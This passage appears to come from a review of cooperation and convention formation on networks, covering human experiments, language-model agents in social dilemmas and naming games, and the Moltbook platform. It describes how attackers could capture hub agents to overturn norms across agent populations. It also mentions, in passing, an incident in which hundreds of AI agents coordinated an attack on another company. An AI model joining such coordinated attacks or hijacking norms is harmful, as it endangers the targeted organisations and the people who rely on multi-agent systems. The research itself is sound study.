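In an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2020), software agents raised cooperation in human groups by suggesting new links. The computer players used by Suri and Watts were instead meant to raise it by example.

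*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* provides baselines for judging such programs. Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5% and played 15 rounds. The table gives the final cooperation rate under three conditions.

| Condition | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|
| Fixed network | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations of links | 57.0% |
| Recommendations meant to cluster cooperators | About 61% |

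Groups that received random recommendations ended 14 points above groups on fixed networks, even though the recommendations contained no information about who cooperates. Recommendations designed to bring cooperators together added only about four points more. A plausible reason is that any recommendation prompts people to reconsider a link, and they can use what they already know about the other person.

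A study that compares a link-suggesting program only with a fixed network may therefore overstate how much the program's advice contributes. A fairer comparison is with a program that suggests the same number of changes at random. Cooperation still declined over the 15 rounds under both kinds of recommendation, so these simple programs only slowed the loss.

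## Language-model agents in cooperation games on networks

The computer players in the experiments with people followed simple scripts. A language model can replace a participant more fully because it can read the same instructions and choose its own moves.

### How a language model becomes a player

Researchers describe the game to a language model in a prompt and take its move from the reply. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used this method to repeat the experiment in which 1,229 students played on a lattice and a heterogeneous network. Before the first round, each agent received the payoffs, some worked examples and the goal of maximising its own earnings. Each later prompt gave the agent's last choice and payoff, along with those of each neighbour. The agent replied with a colour, green for cooperation or brown for defection, and a reason. The researchers used colours to make it less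 likely that the model would recognise the game as a prisoner's dilemma and answer from its training data about it.

A language model's parameters stay fixed during a game, so unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, which stores its experience in learned values, it can adapt only to what its current prompt contains. In the search task in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), every move is a separate call to a model with no memory of the last one, and the program sends the whole record again each time.

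The prompt also has to specify what the agent is trying to achieve. In the mathematical models, an agent's success is defined as its payoff. A language model gains nothing from points, so payoffs affect its moves only through the text it reads, which includes the payoff numbers and any statement of how much they matter.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of the prompt can matter. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. When p is zero, contributing costs the player money and protects nobody. The table gives the average contribution per player when p is zero, first with a neutrally worded prompt and then with an added statement that only the player's own cash payoff matters.

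| Model | No goal stated | Own payoff stated as the only goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Three of the five models stopped most of their pointless contributions only when the prompt told them to care about their own payoff, and Grok 4.20 hardly changed even then. Under the original prompt, several models correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher payoff at a given risk, but still contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. "Self-interested" therefore describes a language-model agent's instructions, not necessarily its behaviour.

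### Fifty agents with assigned personalities

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) ran a prisoner's dilemma among 50 copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each copy received one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and agents chose a separate move for each neighbour. The prompt described the agent's personality, the neighbour's personality type, their past games together and the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. It didn't show what anyone else had earned, so agents couldn't copy their most successful neighbour.

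The table shows the results over 20 rounds. All four networks had an average of about four neighbours per agent.

| Network | Cooperation | Clustering coefficient | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.478 | 0.090 | 3.04 |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired | 0.456 | 0.343 | 3.64 |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired | 0.367 | 0.138 | 2.97 |
| Scale-free | 0.420 | 0.261 | 2.50 |

These cooperation rates are the share of links on which both agents cooperated. The share of individual moves that were cooperative was higher, at about 67% on the regular network and 58% on the second small-world network, as inferred from the average payoffs.

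Qiu explains the ranking by arguing that tight local clustering protects cooperators on the regular network, while the shortcuts in a small-world network let exploitative agents reach distant groups. The table contradicts this explanation, because the regular network has the lowest clustering of the four, and its paths are shorter than those of the first small-world network, which had slightly less cooperation.

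A ring of 50 agents with four neighbours each, the usual starting point for making a small-world network, has a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average path of 6.6 links. Qiu's regular network was evidently not such a ring, and its figures look more like those of a random regular network. If it was one, the comparison did not include the clustered network that the explanation is about.

Chance could explain some of the differences between networks, but it is unlikely to explain their ranking. Qiu repeated the simulation with two other random seeds, which changed the networks and the placement of personalities. Cooperation on the regular network was then 0.646 and 0.521, so it varied more between seeds than between networks within any one seed. But in all three seeds, and again with 100 and 300 agents, cooperation was highest on the regular network, lower on the lightly rewired one and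 lower still on the heavily rewired one.

Differences in degree, the number of neighbours each agent has, fit the ranking better than clustering does. Every agent on the regular network has the same degree, rewiring makes degrees less equal, and the scale-free network has the most unequal degrees. In four of the five comparisons with LLaMA, cooperation fell in exactly this order. Qiu did not test this explanation, and it does not hold for Gemma 3, which cooperated most on the scale-free network (0.182, compared with 0.132 to 0.143 on the others).

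### What the agents responded to

Qiu also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Without the line about how many neighbours had cooperated, cooperation fell to between 0.234 and 0.248 on all four networks and the differences between them disappeared, so the network had affected behaviour almost entirely through that line. The design almost guarantees this, because agents treat each neighbour separately, and without the line the network is just a collection of two-player games.

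Other removal tests used games between two agents. Deleting the record of past moves left average cooperation at 49%, so the agents apparently made little use of it, which counts against any explanation based on reciprocity.

Removing all personality information had a far larger effect, reducing cooperation to 7%. With personalities, agents of the "thinking" types cooperated 22% of the time and agents of the "feeling" types 76%. Most of the cooperation in these networks therefore came from the personality descriptions Qiu assigned, and the networks affected how much of it lasted once agents interacted.

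### Changing the hubs

Qiu also gave the best-connected 10% of agents on the scale-free network, five hubs in all, the same personality. With one random seed, cooperation was 0.280 when the hubs had a personality described as confident, goal-oriented and averse to weakness, 0.438 when personalities were assigned at random, and 0.675 when the hubs had a personality described as sensitive to others' needs. The order was the same with the other two seeds, but cooperation with the sensitive hubs exceeded the random mix by only 0.14 and 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the first seed.

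Part of this effect would arise even if hubs did not influence their neighbours, because hubs take part in so many of the games. In a network of this kind, five hubs probably touch about half of the links. If the other half stayed at the baseline rate of 0.438, mutual cooperation on the hubs' links would have to be about 12% to produce the low result and 91% to produce the high one. Hubs that mostly defect could easily produce the 12% by themselves, but 91% requires nearly all their neighbours to cooperate too, which suggests that neighbours did respond to considerate hubs.

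Neighbours of considerate hubs may have responded to the hubs' label rather than their moves, though. In two-player games, agents with no assigned personality cooperated more with partners labelled as feeling types, so a hub's neighbours could also cooperate more before the hub had made any move. Repeating the hub test with the labels hidden would show how much of the effect depends on what hubs do.

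The result resembles the finding that a few safe hubs can change a simulated technology race, but the mechanism is different. Developers in the race copied neighbours with higher payoffs, whereas Qiu's agents never saw their neighbours' payoffs. Hubs are also likely targets for anyone trying to influence a network from outside. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a language model proposed campaigns to influence 80 agents on a scale-free network. When the system chose campaigns only for their effect on cooperation, all ten chosen campaigns targeted hubs. The agents followed a formula in which exposure to a campaign raises cooperation, so this is evidence about the choice of targets, not about how language models respond to hubs.

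### Nine models in a human experiment

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the students' 625-position lattice. With the same payoffs and network, the models cooperated at markedly different levels, and Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Llama models that other developers had altered to weaken their alignment training also behaved differently from the originals.

Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so the researchers used it for their main comparison of the two networks.

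| Network | Fixed neighbours | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Heterogeneous | 31.4% | 36.1% |

With fixed neighbours, the networks differed by only 2.3 percentage points, much as they had for the students. Twenty further runs on each fixed network gave similar results. But with reshuffled neighbours, the gap was 12.3 points. Lasting clusters around hubs can't explain that gap. Agents with different numbers of neighbours may have responded differently to the prompt, or the single runs may have been unusual. The finding that topology made little difference therefore applies only to the fixed networks.

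The researchers chose Llama 4 because it matched the students' average on the lattice, so that match is also weaker evidence than it looks. Individual cooperation rates on the fixed lattice varied much less among its agents than among the students, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively. The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from the students, especially after cooperating themselves.

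An average can reveal little about how individuals make their choices. In one supplementary test, the researchers replaced 60% of the lattice agents with players that chose at random, and the typical error in the cooperation curve fell from 9.8 to 4.9 percentage points. Random players cooperate half the time, which pulled Llama 4's low average up towards the students' 37%, so the smaller error doesn't imply that most students chose at random.

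Falsely telling the agent in its prompt that its neighbours were human changed its behaviour substantially, but describing the agent as a high-school student, a man or a woman made no significant difference.

### Eight agents that can change their links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let agents change their network connections during the game. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add a new one based on that agent's last move. In the main comparison, four models controlled two agents each.

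| Starting network | Average degree, start to end | All agents | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma 3 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.25 to 6.5 | 66% | 97% | 94% | 44% | 28% |
| Scale-free | 3.5 to 5.75 | 70% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 31% |
| Random | 2.5 to 5 | 76% | 87% | 100% | 81% | 37% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the high cooperation on the random network to its structure, which they say lets agents interact more broadly. But the networks also began with very different numbers of links. An agent can have at most seven neighbours in a group of eight, so the small-world network was almost complete. Cooperation rose as the starting degree fell, as one would expect from theory whatever the network's shape.

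An even simpler explanation is that some agents on the denser networks may have defected because they could no longer afford to cooperate. With 6.25 neighbours, cooperating costs about 31 cents a round, so an agent that gets nothing back runs out of money after three rounds. With 2.5 neighbours, it can cooperate for eight.

Gemma 3 accounted for nearly all of the overall difference between networks. If it had cooperated 44% of the time on every network, the averages would have been 66%, 68% and 67%. Its cooperation varied even more when all eight agents used the same model, from 19% on the small-world network to 76% on the random one. Mistral cooperated every time on all three networks, and Llama 3 cooperated less on the random network than on the other two. The random network therefore did not increase cooperation for two of the four models.

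Instructions also affected cooperation here, and even a selfish goal raised it. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth and 89% when told to maximise their own. Cooperation may have been a sensible way to get rich, because defectors risked losing their links. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, contributing could never benefit the contributor when the risk was zero, and a similar selfish instruction reduced contributions. The difference makes sense if agents considered the consequences, but these results don't establish that they did.

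### A search task with one extra sentence

A study by He and colleagues is a cleaner test of network structure, although its task is not a social dilemma. Sixteen agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, searched a hidden landscape for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent saw where its three neighbours had searched and what they had found. Agents gave up nothing by sharing this information, so the study measures how discoveries spread, not whether agents make sacrifices.

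The eight networks all had 16 agents and three neighbours per agent, but their average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. In an earlier experiment with the same layouts, people earned more on networks with shorter paths. The language-model agents at first showed no clear effect of path length. In 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, they chose the exact centre of the grid, so neighbours had no new information to share.

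The researchers then added one sentence to the first prompt, telling agents to choose their starting point at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.44 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while differences between networks accounted for less than 3 points. Agents did significantly better on networks with shorter paths only when the prompt included this sentence.

Even then, the advantage disappeared by the last round. Agents searched close to a neighbour's previous location in 86% of later moves, compared with 54% for people, and soon gathered in the same area. Copies of one model with the same instructions may quickly lose the differences that a network could spread.

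### Tests with current commercial models

The network studies used open-weight models, many of them small and several old. Studies with newer commercial models have so far looked only at groups in which every agent interacts with every other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three social dilemmas. Welfare collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew, at a rate that depended on the model and the game. Gemini was the most robust in a public goods game, but its strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups and failed badly in large ones.

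These are also the cheaper models in their families. Using them is reasonable for studying large numbers of agents, but it leaves open whether the most capable models would respond more to their position in a network.

Huynh and colleagues did not vary a network either, but their mixed groups suggest one way network structure could matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed exactly its share, so all-Gemini groups always reached the target. Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the last round, and groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 contributed more than their share, so groups of either could make up for the same shortfall.

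How unreliable agents are grouped can therefore matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a system of 36 agents includes six Qwen agents and is divided into six groups, each needing exact contributions to meet its target. Putting one Qwen agent in each group endangers all six targets, while putting them all in one group endangers only one. A network that disperses unreliable agents could do more damage than one that clusters them, though this would reverse if each group had some generous members who could cover a shortfall.

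Operators could also reintroduce copying, which the agents themselves don't do, by switching to models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread if lower-earning agents adopted the models of higher-earning ones. In a population of six, all in one group, this favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its partners. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk. An operator who compares agents only with their immediate partners could therefore select a model that makes its group more likely to fail.

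### Weighing the model, the prompt and the network

The table compares the largest differences in three studies that varied the network. Differences are in percentage points of cooperation, except for the search task, where they are in payoff points.

| Study | Between networks | Between models | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | 11 | 42 | 24 |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 10 | 69 | 28 |
| He and colleagues | Less than 3 | One language model only | 9 |

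The figures for Qiu compare the four networks in the first set of runs, three models on the regular network, and prompts with and without the line about neighbours. The figures for Fardnia and colleagues compare the mixed groups on each network, the four models on the small-world network, and the three instructions.

The choice of model made the largest difference wherever researchers varied it, and the results from the nine models tested by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues are consistent with this. This is probably the safest conclusion, because it holds across different games and prompts. It is less certain whether the prompt or the network matters more. A researcher can make the effect of prompts look larger by testing more extreme ones, and most of these networks were small and had similar average degrees. He and colleagues themselves warn against a general ranking, which would need an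 experiment that varies prompt and network together.

The averages also hide how strongly the factors depend on each other. Changing the network shifted Gemma 3's results by 57 points in groups that used only that model, but didn't change Mistral's. One sentence about starting points determined whether gpt-oss-120b benefited from short paths. The network has little effect when a model always cooperates or when the prompt leaves out what neighbours did.

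Results for one model don't reliably predict results for another, and a network that supported cooperation among people or simple copying agents may not support it among language-model agents. The most useful next experiment would test the same current models on many networks with equal degree but different clustering, under several prompts, and repeat each combination often enough to distinguish the network's effect from chance variation.

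## How networks spread and protect shared conventions

A convention is a shared behaviour where each agent does best by doing what its partners do. Once everyone drives on the right, for example, nobody gains by driving on the left. This makes an established convention self-sustaining, unlike cooperation in the donation game, where agents are always tempted to defect. A network can still affect which convention agents adopt, how quickly they agree on it and how many determined agents it takes to replace it.

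Responsible behaviour can become a convention too. If software agents refuse to deal with partners whose security checks differ from their own, each agent does best by using the same checks as its partners, whether strict or lax. The harmful convention of lax checks is then as stable as the responsible one.

### Why more links can make up for less rationality

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) analyses a stag hunt on a network. Each agent either works on a joint task with all its neighbours or stays idle. An agent that works loses θ per neighbour and gains 1 for each neighbour who also works. An agent with k neighbours, n of whom work, therefore earns n − θk by working and nothing by staying idle.

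The agents use log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen agent looks at what its neighbours are doing and works with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(n-\theta k)}}.$$

The number β measures how rational the agent is. When β is zero, the agent picks either option with equal probability, and when β is very high, it always picks the better one. The curve has the same shape as the Fermi rule in the technology race, but here an agent compares its own two options instead of comparing its payoff with a neighbour's.

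Suppose θ = 0.3, β = 1 and all of an agent's neighbours work. With four neighbours, the agent earns 2.8 by working and does so 94% of the time. With ten, it earns 7 and works 99.9% of the time. An agent with more links loses more by making a mistake, so even a fairly careless agent makes fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues derived a bound showing that a β of 6.1 is enough for 14 agents with four neighbours each to all be working at least 90% of the time in the long run. With eight neighbours each, half that β is enough.

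In the general argument, each arrangement of working and idle agents has a score. Every link adds 1 − θ if both agents work, θ if both are idle and nothing if they differ. The long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to e raised to β times its score. If θ is below one half, the arrangement in which everyone works has the highest score. A new link adds at least as much to that score as to any other, so everyone working becomes more likely.

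By the same argument, more links can also make a worse convention more certain. When θ = 0.7, everyone would earn 0.3 per link if all worked, but the arrangement in which everyone is idle has the higher score.

The error rate also depends on how the links are distributed. With θ = 0.3 and β = 1, an agent with four working neighbours stays idle by mistake 5.7% of the time. If half the agents have two and the other half have six, the error rates are 19.8% and 1.5%, an average of 10.6%. The average is higher because losing two neighbours adds more mistakes than gaining two prevents.

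Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024) claim in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate* that a regular network always does better than an irregular one with the same number of links. In their example with 20 agents and 100 links, the regular network did better than all 100 randomly generated networks. Their proof assumes that a set of scores with a smaller variance always has a smaller sum of exponentials, which isn't true in general. Wang and colleagues claim only that regular networks are best when β is small or the network is very large.

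Both papers sum payoffs over links. If agents averaged them instead, a mistake would reduce an agent's payoff by the same amount however many neighbours it had, and this reason for adding links would disappear. The results also describe the long run and reveal little about how quickly agents reach agreement, which may be why some experiments with people seem to show the opposite. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, cite one in which groups agreed on a colour in 20 of 27 games on networks with hubs, but in only 11 of 27 on random networks. A game with a time limit rewards fast agreement, which hubs may help groups reach.

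### Majority-following in a well-mixed group

Language-model agents can reach agreement without any reward. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. Then, one at a time, the agents saw all the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026.

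Nine of the ten models tested in groups of 50 followed the same curve. Let m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. An agent chooses the first option with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2Fm}},$$

where F is the model's "majority force". This is the log-linear curve again, with a tendency to conform in place of a payoff.

Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so m = 0.2. If F = 1, an agent picks that option 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. If F = 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time, so the majority grows quickly. A group stays divided when F is below 1. It reaches full agreement within a reasonable time only if F exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

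For most models, F fell as the group grew, so each had a size above which agreement became impractical. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but they get worse at recognising a slight majority as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues found no comparable decline when models did simple counting tasks, so the cause may partly be how models respond to the social prompt. If long lists are the problem, a network that shows each agent only a few neighbours might avoid it, but different agents might then see different local majorities.

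Agreement also doesn't show that the choice is good. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo's warning that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a misaligned state purely by conforming.

### Four language models on four networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game to test what happens when agents interact only with their neighbours. In each interaction, two linked agents each say one of two words, and they succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nothing in the game rewards agreement across the whole population.

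Because running a language model for every move would have been far too expensive, the researchers reused tables from an earlier study. That study had given four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) a description of every possible memory and recorded how likely each model was to produce each word. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. The eleven word pairs included "she/he" and "young/old". Simulations using the tables closely matched those that ran the models directly.

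The populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, on four kinds of network:

- a fully connected network, which is the well-mixed case
- a power-law network with exponent 2.5, with large hubs and 8.6 links per agent on average
- a power-law network with exponent 5, with small hubs and 4.8 links on average
- a random regular network with four links per agent

For GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, consensus was fastest on the fully connected network and became slower in the order the networks are listed. QwQ-32B's largest reported delay was for "she/he", which took 12.2 times as long on the random regular network as in the well-mixed population. Its least affected pair took 1.3 times as long. With 16 links per agent, no QwQ-32B pair took more than 1.8 times as long. The four networks are also listed in order of average number of links, so density could explain much of the ranking. Llama did not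 follow this ranking, and for three word pairs its order was reversed.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. The exceptions were two GPT-4o pairs. In one of them, with 100,000 agents, "she" won every run in the well-mixed population and "he" won every run on the random regular network. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that in well-mixed populations, a model's bias towards one word has more influence as the population grows, until the same word wins every time. A larger population therefore doesn't average out such a bias.

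### When lasting neighbours help

Sparse networks could also produce consensus where well-mixed populations failed. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more. They agreed in every run on the random regular network and on the power-law network with small hubs. On the network with large hubs, they agreed in 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with more agents.

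To find the cause, Passaro and colleagues redrew all the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. Consensus on "young/old" then disappeared, so it had depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. Presumably, neighbours who agree keep confirming each other's word, whereas an agent in a well-mixed population keeps hearing both words. Fixed links rarely helped with "more/less", the other pair on which Llama agents failed to agree. They produced consensus in only 10% of runs on the smallest random regular networks and never on larger ones.

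In cases where agents could reach consensus while keeping the same neighbours, doing so usually slowed them down. Changing who was linked to whom shortened the time to consensus by 14% at the median, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. The delay came from small groups that had settled on the losing word and held out against the rest.

In tightly knit groups, this resistance can prevent agreement altogether. Jones and colleagues had 36 language-model agents choose between red and blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone agreed on the other, and nothing otherwise. The table shows how many of 30 games ended in agreement when GPT-5.6 Sol controlled the agents.

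| Network | No messages | Messages between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| With hubs | 28 | 30 |
| Small-world | 23 | 30 |
| Nine linked groups of four | 0 | 18 |

An agent in a group of four has most of its links inside the group. If the group has settled on red, an agent that follows the majority of its neighbours stays red even if most of the network is blue. Messages helped because agents used them to share what they knew about colours outside their group. Passaro and colleagues used sparse networks without such groups, so their results can't show that every network with few links per agent eventually reaches agreement.

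### Hubs and critical mass

The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention. Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents with memories full of successful uses of one word, then made some of them use the other word every time. They counted the convention as vulnerable when it fell in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical mass across all models, word pairs and directions of change.

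| Position of committed agents | Large hubs (exponent 2.5) | Small hubs (exponent 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, an attacker needs about 260 of the 10,000 agents when choosing the hubs, 1,600 when choosing at random and 3,500 when limited to the agents with the fewest links. In every condition, targeting hubs required no more agents than targeting at random.

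The three medians for this network correspond to about the same share of places in interactions. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they fill about 16% of these places. A random 16% of agents fill the same share, and the 35% with the fewest links fill roughly the same. This calculation is approximate because it uses medians and average degrees, but it suggests that hubs are powerful mainly because they interact more often, and that limiting how often a hub interacts might remove much of its advantage.

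To get the group to adopt their preference, agents at the hubs must also refuse to give in. In experiments with six open-weight models, Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected of 36 agents a preference for red and the others a preference for blue. Whenever these groups agreed, they agreed on blue. The hubs preferred red but earned more by accepting blue than by blocking agreement, whereas the committed agents in the naming game never change their word. In similar experiments with people, well-connected minorities have often won, so this result may not hold beyond the models tested.

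The medians also don't show the large differences between models. The next table compares randomly placed committed agents in well-mixed populations and on random regular networks. The "strong" word is the one that usually wins in a well-mixed population.

| Model | Replacing the strong word: well-mixed / network | Replacing the weak word: well-mixed / network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% / 12.2% | 10.2% / 5.1% |
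| Phi-4 | 28.8% / 12.8% | 26.2% / 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% / 42.2% | 23.0% / 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% / 30.7% | 0.2% / 0.3% |

A test in a well-mixed population would overstate how secure a convention is on a network for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for the weak word with QwQ-32B, but would understate it for Llama's strong word. A norm that a model's bias favours is usually harder to displace, so agents may easily abandon a responsible norm that they adopted only because someone started them on it.

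All these figures come from games with two words. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that a third can change how hard it is to move a population from one convention to another.

Hubs could therefore anchor a responsible norm, but they are also the easiest place from which to replace it. Securing a few hundred hubs may protect thousands of other agents, but an attacker who captures those hubs can use them against everyone else. Making the network more equal only partly solves this problem. In the first table, the network with small hubs is harder to overturn from its hubs but easier to overturn from random positions, although it also has fewer links. More equal networks therefore look better when attackers can choose their targets, unless the operator can reliably guard large hubs. Links also spread errors and bad conduct. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM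 Multi-Agent Networks*, found that a false claim spread further when agents had more links and each link carried a fixed amount of exposure.

### What carries over to costly cooperation

The critical masses above can't be used to estimate how many committed cooperators it would take to produce cooperation in a social dilemma. In the donation game, a committed cooperator gives its neighbours the same benefit whether they cooperate or defect, so defecting still saves each of them c per link. The temptation to defect can also overturn cooperation without a committed minority.

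The effect of adding links also reverses in the donation game, where more links make cooperation rarer. If agents used log-linear learning with β = 1 and c = 1, an agent with four neighbours would cooperate 1.8% of the time and one with ten neighbours about 0.005% of the time. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c for each neighbour, and agents are less likely to choose an action when it loses them more.

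The finding that lasting neighbours matter applies better to cooperation. Redrawing the links ended the agreement on "young/old", much as reshuffling people's positions ended stable cooperation on the ring. The finding about hubs applies only in part. Hubs also spread behaviour in models where agents copy successful neighbours, and giving hubs considerate personalities raised cooperation among language-model agents. But a hub in the naming game can change what its neighbours do without earning more than they do.

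Sanctions can turn a costly act into a convention. Suppose acting responsibly costs an agent 1 per neighbour, and each responsible neighbour fines an irresponsible one 2. An agent then does better by acting responsibly when more than half of its neighbours do, which is the stag hunt with a threshold of one half. The people the norm protects don't need to be linked to the network, because agents within it impose the fines. Critical mass and the position of hubs then matter for responsible behaviour, provided that agents keep imposing the fines. If fining is costly, each agent would rather leave it to others, and the social dilemma returns.

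## AI agents observed outside designed experiments

In two cases from 2026, large numbers of AI agents interacted outside any cooperation game that researchers had set up. One is Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents. The other is an incident at OpenAI in which hundreds of agents worked together on an attack against another company.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026, and Meta later bought it. Agents post in topic communities, comment, reply to comments and vote, while people are meant only to watch.

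*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents typically get onto Moltbook. A person runs an agent program called OpenClaw on their own computer and installs a Moltbook add-on. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post. From 5 February, it did this every 30 minutes.

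### Turning comments into a network

Researchers usually map Moltbook by drawing a link from each commenter to the agent whose post or comment it answers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) does this for the platform's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses data from 2 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses data up to 4 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues covered 40 days.

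*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 days but counted only comments made directly on posts, because the downloadable data did not include replies to comments. The last column of the table gives reciprocity, the share of links that the other agent returned at some point.

| Study | Agents | Directed links | What counts as a link | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
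| Holtz | 5,981 | 70,145 | Comments and replies | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 | 161,320 | Comments and replies | Few (no percentage given) |
| Li and colleagues | 22,021 | 209,504 | Comments and replies | 12.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | About 120,000 | 1,151,825 | Comments and replies | 3.3% |
| Price and colleagues | 14,067 | About 109,000 | Comments on posts only | 1.0% |

The share of returned links varies partly because the studies define a link differently. If one agent comments on another's post and the author replies, most of these networks contain a link in each direction, but the one by Price and colleagues contains only the link for the comment. Their data also stopped at 100 comments per post, so they missed links to the most popular authors. Definitions don't explain all of the variation, because the share also fell from 19.7% to 3.3% among studies that included replies.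 The platform grew enormously in that time, and the studies also differed in how many replies they collected.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the 3.3% of ties that are mutual on Moltbook with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. The Twitter figure is based on follows rather than replies, and people had far longer than the agents' 40 days to return a link, so although mutual ties are clearly rare on Moltbook, the size of the gap is uncertain.

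The same agents can form a sparse or a dense network, depending on how a link is defined. In Price and colleagues' comment network, only about 0.1% of pairs had a link. They also built a network that linked any two agents that had posted in the same community. It had about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or more than 60% of all possible pairs, because so many agents had posted in the main community.

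Agents have about 6,300 neighbours on average in the first network and 15 in the second. If these were regular networks under death–birth updating, the first could never favour cooperation in the donation game, while the second would favour it once b/c exceeded about 15. Neither network is regular, so these results are only illustrative, but the choice of what counts as a link matters as much here as it did for the zebras.

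### Hubs and triangles

Attention on Moltbook is very unequal. Hou and Ji found that a tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. In the network that Li and colleagues analysed, the median agent had five links and the largest hub had 16,879.

The agents that write many comments are largely different from those that receive many. In the data of Price and colleagues, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, but no agent received comments from more than 423. When the researchers ranked agents by influence as commenters and as recipients of comments, no agent was in the top 20 of both lists.

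Three studies (Holtz; Hou and Ji; Li and colleagues) found that hubs are linked mainly to agents with few links. In the simulations of copying agents, cooperation spread from hub to hub, so this pattern might make it harder for a cooperative hub to influence other hubs. Some hubs do interact, however, as Li and colleagues found a core of 140 agents, each linked to at least 49 others in the core.

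Hou and Ji report more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they compared, and more than in randomly rewired networks with the same degrees. This finding is hard to interpret because there are two ways to calculate clustering for a whole network. Holtz reports both, and they differ by a factor of eleven:

- The average of all agents' clustering coefficients was 0.470.
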